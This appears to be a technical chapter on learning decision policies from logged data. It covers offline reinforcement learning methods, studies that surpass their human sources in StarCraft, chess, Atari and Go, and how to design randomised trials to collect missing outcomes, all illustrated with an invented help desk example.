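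Pessimism counts thin data against an action, whereas baseline bootstrapping keeps choosing the action as often as the staff did. Baseline bootstrapping makes sense if the staff have good reasons for their rare choices. But it requires the staff's probabilities of choosing each action, which an analyst has to estimate when the log comes from people, and it can't raise the probability of an action that nobody has tried.

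### Pessimism over sequences of decisions

In a sequence of decisions, an estimate that is too high by chance can inflate the estimates for earlier decisions. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, therefore apply the penalty at every decision. Their method starts at the last one. For each state and action, it adds the estimated reward to the estimated value of the next state, subtracts a penalty large enough to cover the likely error, and replaces any negative result with zero. The highest result across actions becomes the value of the state, and the method moves back one decision.

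Jin and colleagues prove that if the margins do cover the errors, then

shortfall from the best policy ≤ 2 × sum of the margins that the best policy would meet on its way

Margins in situations that the best policy never reaches don't count toward the error, so the log only needs to cover that policy. The remaining error comes from having little data along the best policy's path. For problems in which rewards and transitions are linear in known features, this error is provably unavoidable, up to factors that depend on the number of features and the horizon.

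In this example, which leaves out replacements, each help desk customer's device fails three times, and how well a response works doesn't depend on earlier responses. With 10,000 such customers, the log has about 100 call-backs for each of the three failures, with a margin of 0.092. Calling back every time yields 2.1 successes per customer on average, and the shortfall is guaranteed to be at most 2 × 3 × 0.092 = 0.55. Only about one customer in a million got three call-backs in a row, so an estimate that matches whole histories would have almost no data to use. The improvement over that estimate comes entirely from assuming that earlier responses don't matter.

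Neural networks don't keep a count of cases for each state and action, so margins are harder to compute, and researchers have looked for other ways to be cautious. Liu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration*, change how the value estimates are updated. They prove that in certain settings this change finds approximately the best policy among those that stay within the states and actions the log explored.

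### Conservative Q-learning

Conservative Q-learning changes what a network learns instead of subtracting a margin afterwards. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train the usual estimates Q(s, a) of total reward, and each round of training does four things:

1. Compute the usual target for each logged step.
2. Move Q(s, a) for the logged action towards that target.
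3. Lower the estimates of the actions that currently look best in the logged states, whether or not anyone took them.
4. Raise the estimates of the logged actions by a matching amount.

In the most common version, the network minimises

α · [log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, logged a)] + ½ · (Q(s, logged a) − target)²

averaged over the log. The logarithm is close to the highest estimate when one action stands far above the rest, so an action with an unrealistic estimate gets most of the downward push. An action that appears often in the log gets pushed up as often as down, while an unlogged action only gets pushed down. The number α sets the strength of this effect.

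For a single decision with exact averages, the effect on a policy's estimated value has a simple form:

estimated value = true value − α · (average squared importance weight − 1)

The subtracted term is α times the variance of the weights. For the policy that refunds half the tickets and repairs the other half, the average squared weight is 3.06, so the variance is 2.06 and α = 0.01 lowers the estimate from 0.55 to 0.529. Only the policy's overall value is too low; the estimate for refunds alone is slightly too high, at 0.504, because refunds are so common in the log. Kumar and colleagues chose this deliberately, since lowering every estimate would make the learner more cautious than necessary.

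This penalty doesn't shrink as the log grows, unlike the two standard errors in the earlier example. With α = 0.002, always repairing scores 0.580 and always calling back scores 0.502, whether the log has 10,000 tickets or ten billion. Any α above about 0.0011 makes the learner choose repairs, however large the log gets. Kumar and colleagues note that the α needed to guarantee a low estimate falls as data accumulate, so whoever trains the model has to reduce α as the log grows.

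In tests that included simulated robots and video games, the method often earned two to five times the final reward of earlier offline methods. On several data sets collected from people, it was the only method to beat behaviour cloning, which trains a model to copy the logged actions.

### Implicit Q-learning

Conservative Q-learning still computes estimates for unlogged actions in order to lower them. Ilya Kostrikov, Ashvin Nair and Sergey Levine proposed a method in 2021, implicit Q-learning, that never computes them during training. It has three parts:

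1. Learn a value V(s) for each state from the estimates Q(s, a) of the logged actions only, with a lopsided penalty for errors. If V is below Q, the squared error counts τ, and if it is above, it counts 1 − τ. A τ near 1 pulls V towards the best logged action.
2. Move Q(s, a) towards the logged reward plus the discounted V of the next logged state. The usual search for the best next action is gone.
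3. Train a policy to copy the logged actions, with more weight on those whose Q is well above V.

At the help desk, τ = 0.5 gives V = 0.511, the desk's current success rate. Raising τ to 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 increases V to 0.555, 0.605 and 0.683. As τ approaches 1, V approaches 0.70, the success rate for call-backs. It can't reach 0.80, the rate for replacements, because the calculation never includes replacements.

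In the copying step, each ticket gets a weight that grows exponentially with Q − V. If the weight rises by a factor of e for every 0.1 of extra success, the resulting policy refunds 74 per cent of tickets, repairs 20 per cent and calls back 6 per cent, for a success rate of 0.53. If it rises by a factor of e for every 0.02, the policy calls back 94 per cent, for a success rate of 0.69. Steeper weighting moves the policy towards the best action, but also makes it depend more on the accuracy of the estimates for rare actions. The method does not lower estimates that are based on few cases, so the policy can still favour an action whose few logged cases happened to go well.

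### Where these methods fail

One weakness of tying a learner to the log is that most of the log may be bad. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tested conservative Q-learning on simulated walking and running robots, with logs that mixed an expert's actions with random ones. The larger the share of random data, the worse the learned policy. The penalty formula suggests that the learner avoids the best actions in the log because they are uncommon. A policy that always takes the expert's action in some state incurs a penalty of α if that action makes up half the log there, and 9α if it makes up a tenth.

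Choosing how cautious a method should be is also hard. Each method has at least one setting that controls this, such as α, τ or the minimum number of cases, and the help desk examples show that changing it can change which action the method picks. Researchers with a simulator can run each version and keep the best. With only a log, they have to estimate the value of the policy each setting produces, which requires the same overlap as any other evaluation. The noisy, near-optimal logs in most benchmarks can hide this problem. In their study of passive data collection, Xiao and colleagues argue that these logs lead researchers towards methods that exploit them, such as pessimistic algorithms.

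Larger logs have not solved the difficulty with long sequences. In 2025, Seohong Park, Sergey Levine and others trained offline methods on difficult simulated tasks with logs up to a thousand times larger than usual. Many stopped improving well short of the best possible performance. The researchers attributed this mainly to the long horizon. Performance rose substantially when they shortened it, for example by having the learner use several logged steps before relying on its own estimates.

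## How far a learner can surpass the source of its data

The invented help desk solves 51.1 per cent of its customers' problems. A learner that has only the desk's log could raise this to 70 per cent by calling every customer back, but it could not discover that replacements solve 80 per cent. Without assumptions about untried actions, the best value a learner can reach, even with an endless log, is

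ceiling = average over contexts x of the highest q(x, a) among actions with μ(a | x) > 0

The room for improvement is the difference between this ceiling and the value of the logging policy. At the help desk it is 0.70 − 0.511 = 0.189. It would be zero if the staff always answered the same kind of ticket in the same way, however good or bad the answer was. A log therefore offers the most room when the people who made the decisions sometimes chose the best action but often chose a worse one.

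A learner can surpass the source of its data by choosing the best logged actions more often, averaging out individual mistakes, pooling many people's decisions, or joining the good parts of different episodes. Averaging and pooling can work even without recorded outcomes.

### Choosing the best logged actions more often

The most direct way for a learner to surpass the source of its data is to find which of the source's actions worked best and take them every time. This requires recorded outcomes, enough cases of the better actions, and no confounding. When the better actions are rare, the learner needs a large log. At the help desk, a pessimistic learner would not switch to call-backs until the log had about 3,500 tickets.

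A tempting shortcut is to copy only the cases that ended well. The desk's 10,000 tickets include 5,110 successes, of which 4,500 are refunds, 540 repairs and 70 call-backs. A model that copied these would still refund 88 per cent of tickets, and it would succeed 51.3 per cent of the time, hardly better than the staff. Copying only successes keeps each action in proportion to μ(a) · q(a), which gives

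new value = old value + (variance of the success rates of the logged actions) / (old value)

The variance here is about 0.0012, because nearly all tickets are refunds. The shortcut works well only if success depends mostly on the action, but success at the help desk depends mostly on luck, so the successful tickets look much like the others.

The same problem is worse in games, because a whole series of decisions shares one result. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues, 2023) trained agents on 1.4 million recorded games of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which two players build armies and fight in real time. The recorded players were people in the top 22 per cent of the game's online ranking. Each player makes about 1,250 recorded decisions per game, with roughly 10²⁶ possible actions at each one, and the log has a single win or loss at the end.

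The researchers first trained a network to copy the players, then tried different selections of games. They measured each version by its win rate against the strongest of the game's built-in opponents that does not cheat:

| Games used for training | Player records | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| All games | 2,776,466 | 84% |
| Games by much stronger players | 64,894 | 65% |
| Only the wins of those players | 32,447 | 51% |
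| All games, then extra training on wins of the very best players | 21,836 in the extra stage | 89% |

Better examples did not make up for having fewer of them. Selecting them helped only when the network had already learned the basics from everyone's examples.

Mathieu and colleagues then used the game results to judge individual actions. They trained a second network to predict, from any position, how the game would end for the player in the log. If the prediction improves after an action, the action was probably better than usual in that position, and training makes the agent more likely to choose it. The agent started as the copy of the human players, and this training changed only how it chose what to do and how long to wait before the next action. The other five parts of each action, such as which units to move, still came from the copy.

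This was a single step of improvement, since the predictions described how the human players fared and stayed fixed. When the researchers updated the predictions to describe the new policy, its win rate rose and then fell, while the policy drifted ever further from the logged actions. The best agent planned ahead with a learned model of the game, but a model trained to copy those planned moves got worse when it planned again. Deep Q-learning, which looks for the highest estimate among all actions, won no games against the built-in opponent.

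| Agent | Trained on | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the human players | Log | 1380 |
| Copy with extra training on the best players' wins | Log | 1485 |
| Three agents that also learned from results | Log | 1548 to 1578 |
| Older copy with a separate network for each of the game's three factions | Log | 1545 |
| The older copy after further training by playing | Log and new games | 2968 |

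On this scale the built-in opponent has a rating of 1000. The best agent is rated 198 points above the plain copy, so it would win about three in four games between them. All the ratings come from games the agents actually played, so they do not depend on importance weights or a reward model. But the opponents were seven programs, and none of the human players in the log took part, so the results show that learning from outcomes beats copying people but not that the agents beat the people in the log.

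### Averaging out individual mistakes

Suppose a clerk knows the best of four responses to every ticket but picks one of the four at random 30 per cent of the time. If the best response works 80 per cent of the time and the others work 40 per cent of the time, the clerk succeeds with 71 per cent of tickets. A model that always gives the clerk's most common response to each kind of ticket succeeds with 80 per cent, and it can learn to do this without any record of outcomes.

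An exact copy would do no better than the clerk, because it would copy the clerk's random choices too. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves this for any group of people who face the same situations equally often. The copy takes each action with the group's average probability, so it earns the group's average reward, which cannot exceed that of the best member. To do better, the model has to favour the actions to which it assigns the highest probability. This is controlled by a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, the model chooses each action with its learned probability, while near 0 it nearly always chooses the most likely action, which amounts to a majority vote.

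Zhang and colleagues tested the vote in chess. They took about a billion games from the website Lichess and trained models only on games by players rated below a cap. The training text gave the moves and result of each game, but not the board positions, the rules or the players' ratings. Each model then played 300 games against three levels of the chess program Stockfish, and it lost a game if it failed five times in a row to produce a legal move.

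The chess models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at roughly 1450 to 1500 when the temperature was close to zero. This result confirms with real games that a model can play better than every player it learned from. The comparison with human players is slightly indirect, because the researchers linked the ratings to the human scale by first playing Stockfish against programs that imitate people at known levels.

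A majority vote helps most in a few critical positions. Sampling at a near-zero temperature approximates such a vote. Across 100 games by the weakest model, it raised Stockfish's estimate of the probability of winning by an average of only 2.2 percentage points per move, but by more than 5 points in some positions. The model chose Stockfish's preferred move 29.6 per cent of the time, up from 22.6 per cent. Weak players often play sensibly until they make one blunder, and because different players blunder in different ways, the vote removes most of the blunders.

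The third model learned from players rated up to 1500 and did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues measured how much the players' moves varied in common positions, and found less variety at higher rating caps. They explain that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but adding random mistakes to the play of someone rated 2000 does not produce play like that of someone rated 1500. The stronger players share the same weaknesses, so taking a vote among their moves does not remove them. Zhang and colleagues write that their results offer no evidence that a model can devise solutions beyond a human expert.

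StarCraft players' mistakes also partly cancel out. Lowering the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.8 raised the win rate of an agent trained only to imitate players from 84 to 88 per cent against the built-in opponent, and agents that had learned from game results improved by a similar amount.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, measured how many people a vote needs to be accurate. They built a large set of invented facts about entities with fictional names, so that their language model, GPT-2, could not have seen them before. Each simulated expert believed a certain share of the facts and false versions of the rest. When every expert was right about only 20 per cent of the facts, a model trained on text by 100 of them answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly at zero temperature. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts'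 own.

Counting the votes explains this result. On a typical question, 20 experts give the right answer and 80 give wrong ones. If the wrong answers are spread evenly over 50 alternatives, none gets more than about two votes. The experiment drew each error independently, but real people's errors are not independent. If 25 of the 100 experts repeated a mistake they had read in the same article, that mistake would get more votes than the right answer.

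At the help desk, a vote would choose refunds every time, and a call-back would look like one more mistake to remove.

### Pooling the decisions of many people

People make fewer mistakes on subjects they know, and they may take on more cases in those subjects. Suppose a help desk has two clerks and receives equal numbers of phones and laptops. Ana solves 80 per cent of phone problems and 40 per cent of laptop problems, and Ben does the reverse. Working alone, either clerk would solve 60 per cent of all tickets. If Ana takes 90 per cent of the phone tickets and Ben takes 90 per cent of the laptop tickets, a model that copies the pooled log solves 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 76 per cent.

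Abreu and colleagues give a condition that any such gain must satisfy. Write r(a) and r(b) for the average rewards of two experts in a given context, and g(a) and g(b) for the probabilities that a case in that context comes from each. An exact copy of the pooled log can outperform both experts only if

average over contexts of [r(a) − r(b)] · [g(a) − g(b)] > 0

Each expert has to be overrepresented where he or she is better. In the example, the product is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 for both phones and laptops. If the desk assigned tickets at random, both products would be zero and the copy would solve 60 per cent of tickets, no more than either clerk.

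They tested this by dividing their invented facts into 5,000 fields and giving each simulated expert different levels of knowledge in each. An expert wrote about a fact with probability α · s + (1 − α), where s is the expert's accuracy in that field. At α = 0.8, an expert is five times as likely to write about a fact in a field he knows perfectly as in one where he is always wrong. At α = 1, he never writes about fields where he is always wrong. With enough experts and α close to 1, the model reached high accuracy even though each expert knew only a small part of the facts, as little as 1 per cent in one set of tests.

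Whether a learner has surpassed its source depends on whether the source is a single clerk or the whole desk. The copy solves more tickets than Ana or Ben would alone, but it can't improve on the desk, which already solves 76 per cent because it sends most tickets to the right clerk. A learner with recorded outcomes could solve 80 per cent, because it can learn from them that Ana's way of handling phones works better than Ben's. The log would still have to include phone tickets that Ana handled, and the comparison would be confounded if she got the easy ones. The bail study by Kleinberg and colleagues could use differences between judges because defendants were assigned to them more or less at random.

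Pooling can also produce answers that none of the experts has. Suppose one person knows which country a fictional town is in and another knows who governs that country. Neither can say who governs the town's country, but a model that has learned both facts might. Abreu and colleagues argue that a model can learn to link facts this way from questions where one expert knew both parts, if the general rule is simpler than memorising every answer. This goes beyond the ceiling at the start of this section, but it needs the extra assumption that facts from different people fit together in the same way as facts from one person.

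### Joining good parts of different episodes

A learner can outperform every clerk in its log by combining one clerk's good early decisions with another's good later ones. In another invented example, Ana finds the fault in 90 per cent of devices and fixes half of those, while Ben finds it in 50 per cent and fixes 80 per cent of those. If a device with an undiagnosed fault is never fixed, Ana succeeds with 45 per cent of customers and Ben with 40 per cent. Combining Ana's diagnosis with Ben's repairs would succeed with 0.9 × 0.8 = 72 per cent, even if no customer in the log got both. A learner that copied the pooled log would succeed with 42.5 per cent, the average of the two clerks' rates.

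A learner finds the combination by working backwards, as value-based methods do. It values a device with a known fault at 0.8, because that is the best result anyone achieved from that state, and then values each way of finding the fault by how often it leads there. The log has to contain every step of the sequence, but no single episode has to contain them all. This greatly reduces the data needed for long episodes, such as those of the customers whose devices fail three times.

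Combining Ana's questions with Ben's instructions works only if a device with a known fault represents the same state after her questions as after his. If her questions leave customers too annoyed to follow his instructions, the states differ and the estimate of 72 per cent is too high. Combining records also cannot supply a step that nobody took. Errors in the estimates compound as well, which is why Mathieu and colleagues had to stop after one step of improvement.

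Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi (2019) report the best-known success of this approach in *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They trained DQN, a program that learns to play Atari video games from the screen, five times on each of 60 games and logged everything it did. Each log holds 50 million decisions, or 200 million frames, because DQN makes a decision every fourth frame. They then trained new agents on the logs alone.

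They compared the new agents with the fully trained DQN, the best player in the log, on a scale where random play scores 0 and the fully trained DQN scores 100:

| Agent trained on the log | Median score | Games (of 60) in which it beat the fully trained DQN |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 83.4 | 17 |
| DQN with a newer training procedure | 111.9 | 41 |
| QR-DQN, which predicts a range of results instead of an average | 118.9 | 45 |
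| REM, the researchers' own method | 123.8 | 49 |

REM keeps many estimates of each action's value and trains random mixtures of them, which makes the training targets more stable. None of the methods penalized straying from the log. Using the same log, the original training procedure produced a worse player than the one that generated the data, while a newer procedure produced a better one. Part of the gain therefore comes from using old experience more thoroughly than the original program did.

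The scores come from real play, which also affected the training. Agarwal and colleagues tested each agent in the game after every million frames of training and used the results to decide when to stop, because scores eventually fell with further training. They acknowledge that a learner limited to the log would have to choose when to stop without such tests. The sepsis researchers had to do this because they could not try unfinished policies on patients.

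The size and variety of the logs both mattered. In tests on five games, agents trained on a random tenth of each log matched the fully trained DQN in most of them, but performance collapsed with a hundredth. Agents trained on only the first 20 million frames, when DQN still played poorly, beat the best policy in that shorter log in most games. Copying the logged actions did poorly on the full logs, because those logs mix good and bad play.

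The experiment shows that a log made by an improving player can contain enough information for a learner to surpass the player's final version. It does not measure how much of the gain came from joining parts of different episodes and how much came from choosing better actions in familiar situations.

### Logs that make improvement look easy

An Atari agent's log is unusual, and so are the noisy, near-optimal logs behind most benchmark successes. Xiao and colleagues consider these near-optimal logs unrealistic, and they cite Qin and others, who pointed out in 2021 that the benchmarks omit a comparison with the near-optimal policy without the noise.

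Suppose a policy for a simulated robot succeeds at a task 90 per cent of the time. A researcher adds random movements to create variety, and the resulting log has a success rate of 75 per cent. A learner that reaches 88 per cent from this log has improved on it by 13 points, but it is still worse than the original policy. The learner has mostly removed the noise that the researcher added.

Xiao and colleagues mention another suspicious finding, by Brandfonbrener and others, that one cautious step of improvement on the logging policy does surprisingly well on the benchmarks. The suspected reason is that the tasks and logging policies happen to suit this method. If so, the results are weaker evidence about how it would do on other logs.

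This objection does not affect the three game studies equally. In chess, the model did remove noise, but that noise was the Lichess players' own blunders. No version of those players without blunders existed, so removing them produced something new. The Atari logs cover a program's whole development rather than the play of a noisy expert, but they are just as unlike ordinary records. Atari games have at most 18 possible actions at each step, and the program deliberately tried random ones and kept every result, including those from when it was a beginner. A doctor's records, by contrast, contain few deliberate experiments and no treatments chosen without medical knowledge.

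StarCraft is the closest of the three to a record of skilled people at work. The players were trying to win, nobody added noise, and the possible actions far outnumber the logged ones. Learning from results added at most about 200 rating points over imitation alone. The older imitation model gained more than 1,400 points when it went on to train by playing. These gains are not a fair comparison of the two methods, because the additional training used several orders of magnitude more computing power, but they do not suggest that a learner could reach top-level play from the human games alone.

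### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program by Google's subsidiary DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles in Go, by four games to one. The 37th move of the second game became famous because a human would hardly ever have played it. In a post about the match, Google put the chance at one in 10,000 but did not explain the calculation.

The figure probably comes from the network that AlphaGo used to predict human moves. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes this network in the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion, Fan Hui. The network learned from 30 million positions in games that people played on an online server, and it predicted the human move correctly 57 per cent of the time. The version that beat Lee Sedol a few months later used a similar approach.

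None of the four ways of learning from a log would have been likely to find move 37. The move's probability of one in 10,000 is not zero, so overlap holds in principle. But a log would need about 10,000 games that reach the same position to contain one example, and positions in the middle of a Go game almost never recur. Averaging at a temperature of 0.5 would make such a move thousands of times rarer still. In human games, a rare brilliant move and a rare blunder look alike until someone works out the moves that follow.

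Lee Sedol's 78th move in the fourth game, which led to his only win, also had an estimated one in 10,000 chance of being played. People can therefore find moves like these. Lee found his by thinking about the position during the game, and AlphaGo also calculated as it played.

AlphaGo's search plays out possible continuations of the game, and at each step it follows the move with the highest sum of two numbers:

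- the average evaluation of the positions it has so far reached through that move;
- a bonus proportional to P / (1 + N), where P is the human-trained network's probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has tried it.

A move with P = 0.3 starts with a bonus 3,000 times that of a move with P = 0.0001, so the search rarely tries an unusual move at first. If it does try one and evaluates the resulting positions highly, it returns to that move. AlphaGo then plays the move that the search has tried most often. Human games therefore influence which moves AlphaGo searches first but do not decide which move it plays.

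The human games had too few independent outcomes to learn the evaluations from. Silver and colleagues first trained a network to predict the winner from positions in those games, and it memorised the results. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on others. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone but share the same result, so millions of positions provide far fewer independent outcomes.

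The researchers solved this by generating new games. They started with the network that copied human moves and improved it by having it play earlier versions of itself, until it won more than 80 per cent of its games against the original copy. This stronger network then played 30 million games against itself, and the researchers took one position from each. A prediction network trained on these positions had an error of 0.226 on them and 0.234 on other positions. Self-play provided independent results from players stronger than the copy, in positions that human games might never have reached.

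The human games were still useful, because the network trained to copy them guided the search better than the stronger network trained by self-play. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because people consider a variety of promising moves, whereas the self-play network concentrates on one.

Later versions showed that the human log was not necessary. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes AlphaGo Zero, which began with random moves and learned only from games against itself. After three days of training, it won all 100 games against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. A network of the same design trained on human games was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught program overtook it in strength within 24 hours. A longer-trained AlphaGo Zero won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had a nearly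 identical learning method but also used human games and hand-designed inputs. AlphaGo Zero eventually preferred some previously unknown corner sequences.

Trying new moves is unusually easy in Go. A computer can apply the rules exactly, so each trial takes a fraction of a second and harms nobody, and an agent that tries a bad move millions of times learns that it is bad. None of this is true of testing a new treatment for sepsis, or even of sending replacements to the help desk's customers.

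### Recent gains from logs and from new trials

Recent systems often combine recorded data with new trials, which makes it hard to see where an improvement comes from. In November 2025 the robotics company Physical Intelligence described π\*0.6, a model that controls robot arms. It learned first from recorded demonstrations, with each action labeled as better or worse than expected. When it controls a robot, it is given the "better" label. Similarly, the network in the StarCraft study received each player's rating during training and the highest possible rating when it played.

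The robots then practised their target tasks, which included making espresso, folding laundry and assembling boxes, while people stepped in to correct them. The company trained the model again on these attempts and corrections. The most impressive results came after this practice, so they do not show what demonstrations alone can achieve. The corrections also showed the robots what to do in situations that their own mistakes had created, which neither the old log nor the robots' own trials could show them.

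Among language models, the forecasting results of Turtel and colleagues are a clearer case of improvement from records alone, but forecasting has no missing outcomes. When an agent's choices determine which outcomes it sees, recent systems such as *FutureWorld* and Liu and Xiong's program for choosing AI agents mostly collect new outcomes.

When an agent copies a log and then practises, it is useful to compare its performance before and after the practice. The older StarCraft agent went from 1545 to 2968. The Go network began as a copy of human players, and after practice it beat that copy in more than four games out of five. Both gains depended on being able to try an action and see what happened.

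## Collecting the missing outcomes

The Go programs improved because they could try a move and see who won. The hypothetical help desk can also try offering replacements and see what happens, and the manager can calculate the cost beforehand.

### The price of a random trial

Suppose the desk's software turns one refund in ninety, chosen at random, into a replacement. Refunds fall from 90 to 89 per cent of tickets and replacements rise from zero to 1 per cent, so 10,000 tickets produce about 100 replacements. If replacements never work, the desk loses about 50 successes, because refunds would have satisfied half of those customers. Replacements actually work 80 per cent of the time, so the trial would gain about 30 successes. The manager can't know that in advance and should plan for losing 50 successes and paying for the devices.

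Because the software picks at random, the trial rules out confounding, and the log can store the exact propensity. The timing of the draw determines which customers the results describe. If the software draws after a clerk has chosen a refund, the trial shows how replacements work for customers whom clerks would refund. Those customers may differ from the rest if clerks match the response to the customer.

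The number of replacements needed depends on the question:

| What the manager wants to know | Replacements | Tickets at 1 per cent | Largest possible loss of successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether replacements beat refunds | about 20 | 2,000 | 10 |
| Their success rate, with a standard error of 0.04 | 100 | 10,000 | 50 |
| Their success rate, with a standard error of 0.02 | 400 | 40,000 | 200 |
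| Their success rate, with a standard error of 0.01 | 1,600 | 160,000 | 800 |

Twenty replacements are usually enough for the comparison with refunds because the gap is wide. If the true success rate is 0.80, at least 15 of the 20 will succeed about four times in five. If replacements worked only half the time, that would happen about one time in fifty.

The largest possible loss depends on how many replacements the desk sends, not how fast it sends them. At 4 per cent of tickets, the desk would have its 400 replacements after 10,000 tickets, with the same 200 successes at risk. A slow trial is still safer because, if it takes a week to learn whether a replacement worked, a fast trial will have sent many more before the first failures come back.

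Comparing replacements with call-backs takes longer because the log contains few of either. After 100 replacements, the standard error of the estimated difference is 0.06, and the true difference is 0.10. A trial of 40,000 tickets would reduce the standard error to about 0.03, partly because it would also add about 400 call-backs.

### Choosing what to randomise

A website with 10,000 items can't try each of them on every kind of visitor. Douglas and colleagues, whose work on logging design also covers missing actions, calculate which propensities give the inverse propensity estimator the smallest error. The answer depends on what the designer knows before the logging starts:

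| What the designer knows | Best logging policy |
|---|---|
| Neither the target policy nor the success rates | Take every action equally often |
| Only the success rates | Take better actions more often |
| Only the target policy | Run the target policy |
| Both | Take each action in proportion to π(a \| x) · √q(x, a) |

Their example for the last row has two items. Visitors stream the popular one 90 per cent of the time when it is shown, and the other one 10 per cent of the time. The target policy shows the popular item to 10 per cent of visitors, and the best logging policy shows it to 25 per cent. By the variance formula, the logging policy needs about a quarter fewer visitors than the target policy to reach the same precision. Visitors also stream something 30 per cent of the time during logging, compared with 18 per cent under the target policy.

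This double gain is due in large part to the inverse propensity estimator, whose avoidable error is largest for items with high rewards. An analyst could instead average the results for each item separately and weight the two averages by 0.1 and 0.9. Running the target policy would then be the best design, and its variance would be lower than that of the optimised log with the inverse propensity estimator. Separate averages require contexts that recur, so the result of Douglas and colleagues is still useful. They leave estimators with a reward model to future work.

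If the target policy always takes the same action in a given context, the best logging policy under their formula is the target policy itself. For the policy of always replacing, only replacement tickets carry any information, so no other log would be more informative. A manager who wants to use one log to evaluate three such policies (always repair, always call back, always replace) should split the tickets almost evenly, at 31, 33 and 36 per cent.

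Those percentages rely on success rates that the manager doesn't yet know. Douglas and colleagues show that using noisy predictions instead can produce a worse log than running the target policy. They recommend shrinking each prediction towards the average for its context, using the formula from the example of the ten untried responses. They estimate how much to shrink by comparing old predictions with logged rewards. For an action missing from the old log, this assumes that the model predicts untried actions as accurately as tried ones.

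#### How little is worth trying

Trying an action very rarely gives estimates with enormous weights, so a designer may wonder if it is better not to try it at all. Douglas and colleagues prove that including an action lowers the mean squared error whenever its propensity exceeds

1 / (q(x, a) · (n · p(x) + 1))

where n is the length of the planned log and p(x) is the share of cases with that context. For replacements over 10,000 tickets of one kind, the threshold is about one in 8,000. If a certain kind of ticket will come in only ten times, the threshold for that kind is 11 per cent.

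For large catalogues, leaving some actions out of the log can give the lowest error. In one simulation with 100,000 possible items, the target policy chose evenly among 200 of them. With only 1,000 records, the best of the simple designs showed the 181 items with the highest predicted rewards, so the log missed at least 19 of the target policy's items. With 100,000 records, the best number of items rose to 249, because more data reduces variance but doesn't make up for items that are never shown. A softmax rule, which gives every item some probability and favours those with high predictions, had about fifty times the error of the 181-item design.

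A log designed in this way for one question lacks outcomes needed to answer the next. Someone who later wants to evaluate an item outside the 181 has the same problem as the help desk's manager. Douglas and colleagues advise against using a logging policy that is too greedy when people don't yet know which policies they will want to evaluate.

The designer also has to consider the people affected by these decisions. Wan and others proposed in 2022 that a logging policy should earn at least a fixed proportion of what the current policy earns. If the help desk set this at 95 per cent and assumed the worst about replacements, it could divert up to 5.1 per cent of tickets from refunds, giving it about 510 replacements from 10,000 tickets. After the first results, it could relax the worst-case assumption and send more replacements.

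### Trying only what the log lacks

A learner with some logged data doesn't have to start from scratch. Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support*, save the new trials for the actions that the log can't settle. For each new case, their method works as follows:

1. For every action that the log covers well, take the log's estimate of its reward and leave it fixed.
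2. For every other action, compute the highest average reward that is still plausible given the trials so far.
3. Select the action with the highest figure.
4. If the log doesn't cover that action well, try it and record the outcome. If the log does, no trial is necessary.

This learner is optimistic, but it can correct itself because each failed trial lowers its estimate for a bad action until it stops choosing that action.

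At the help desk, call-backs have a logged success rate of 0.70, and replacements start with a highest plausible rate of 1. If the first three replacements all failed, the upper end of a 95 per cent range would fall to 0.63, below the call-back rate, and the trial would stop. If replacements worked 60 per cent of the time, ruling out a rate of 0.70 would take about 65 trials and lose six or seven successes compared with calling those customers back. The learner therefore loses few successes in rejecting a bad action, which fails quickly, or a mediocre one, which loses little on each trial. Since replacements work 80 per cent of the time, the learner would nearly always keep sending them.

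Tran-The and colleagues prove a limit on the total reward lost during learning. The loss from new trials grows roughly with the square root of their number, while the loss from errors in the log's estimates grows in proportion to the number of cases, because the method never rechecks those estimates. If the help desk's 100 call-backs had gone unusually well and given an estimated rate of 0.82, the learner could choose call-backs permanently.

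Their second method avoids more trials by using individual logged results. It skips a trial when the case resembles a logged one that turned out well and no untried action could plausibly do better.

In a simulation with 20 actions, 12 of which the log covered well, the second method needed only about 20 per cent as many trials as a learner without a log. The test favoured the method, because the researchers gave it the true rewards of those 12 actions with small random errors added, instead of estimating them from logged data. On three classification data sets, where the methods had to learn from a real log, the basic method did about as well as learning without one, because the log was too small. The second method made the fewest errors on all three. A learner that stayed within the log and tried no actions itself did worst throughout.

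### Deploying, logging and retraining

An organisation can repeatedly run a policy, log the outcomes, train a new policy on that log, and run the new one. Each round's log comes from the latest policy, so the data become concentrated on the actions that seem to work.

The loop breaks down if the new policy jumps too far from the last log. Liu and Xiong, in their work on choosing AI agents, state the requirement as an overlap assumption:

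π′(a | s) ≤ W · π(a | s)

Here π is the current policy, π′ is the new one, and W is a fixed number of at least 1. They satisfy it by multiplying every old probability by a factor close to 1:

π′(a | s) = π(a | s) · (1 + η · u(s, a))

The score u lies between −1 and 1 and is positive for actions that training makes more likely. It averages zero under the old policy, so the new probabilities still add up to 1. With η = 0.5, no action becomes more than one and a half times as likely in a single round. For a single decision, the effective sample size is then at least 80 per cent of the log's size.

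Small steps add up quickly. Suppose that the help desk retrains after every 10,000 tickets with η = 0.5 and that each round favours call-backs as strongly as the formula allows:

| After round | Probability of a call-back | Success rate | Replacements in the next log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.511 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.523 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.41 | 0.587 | 0 |
| 15 | 0.92 | 0.684 | 0 |

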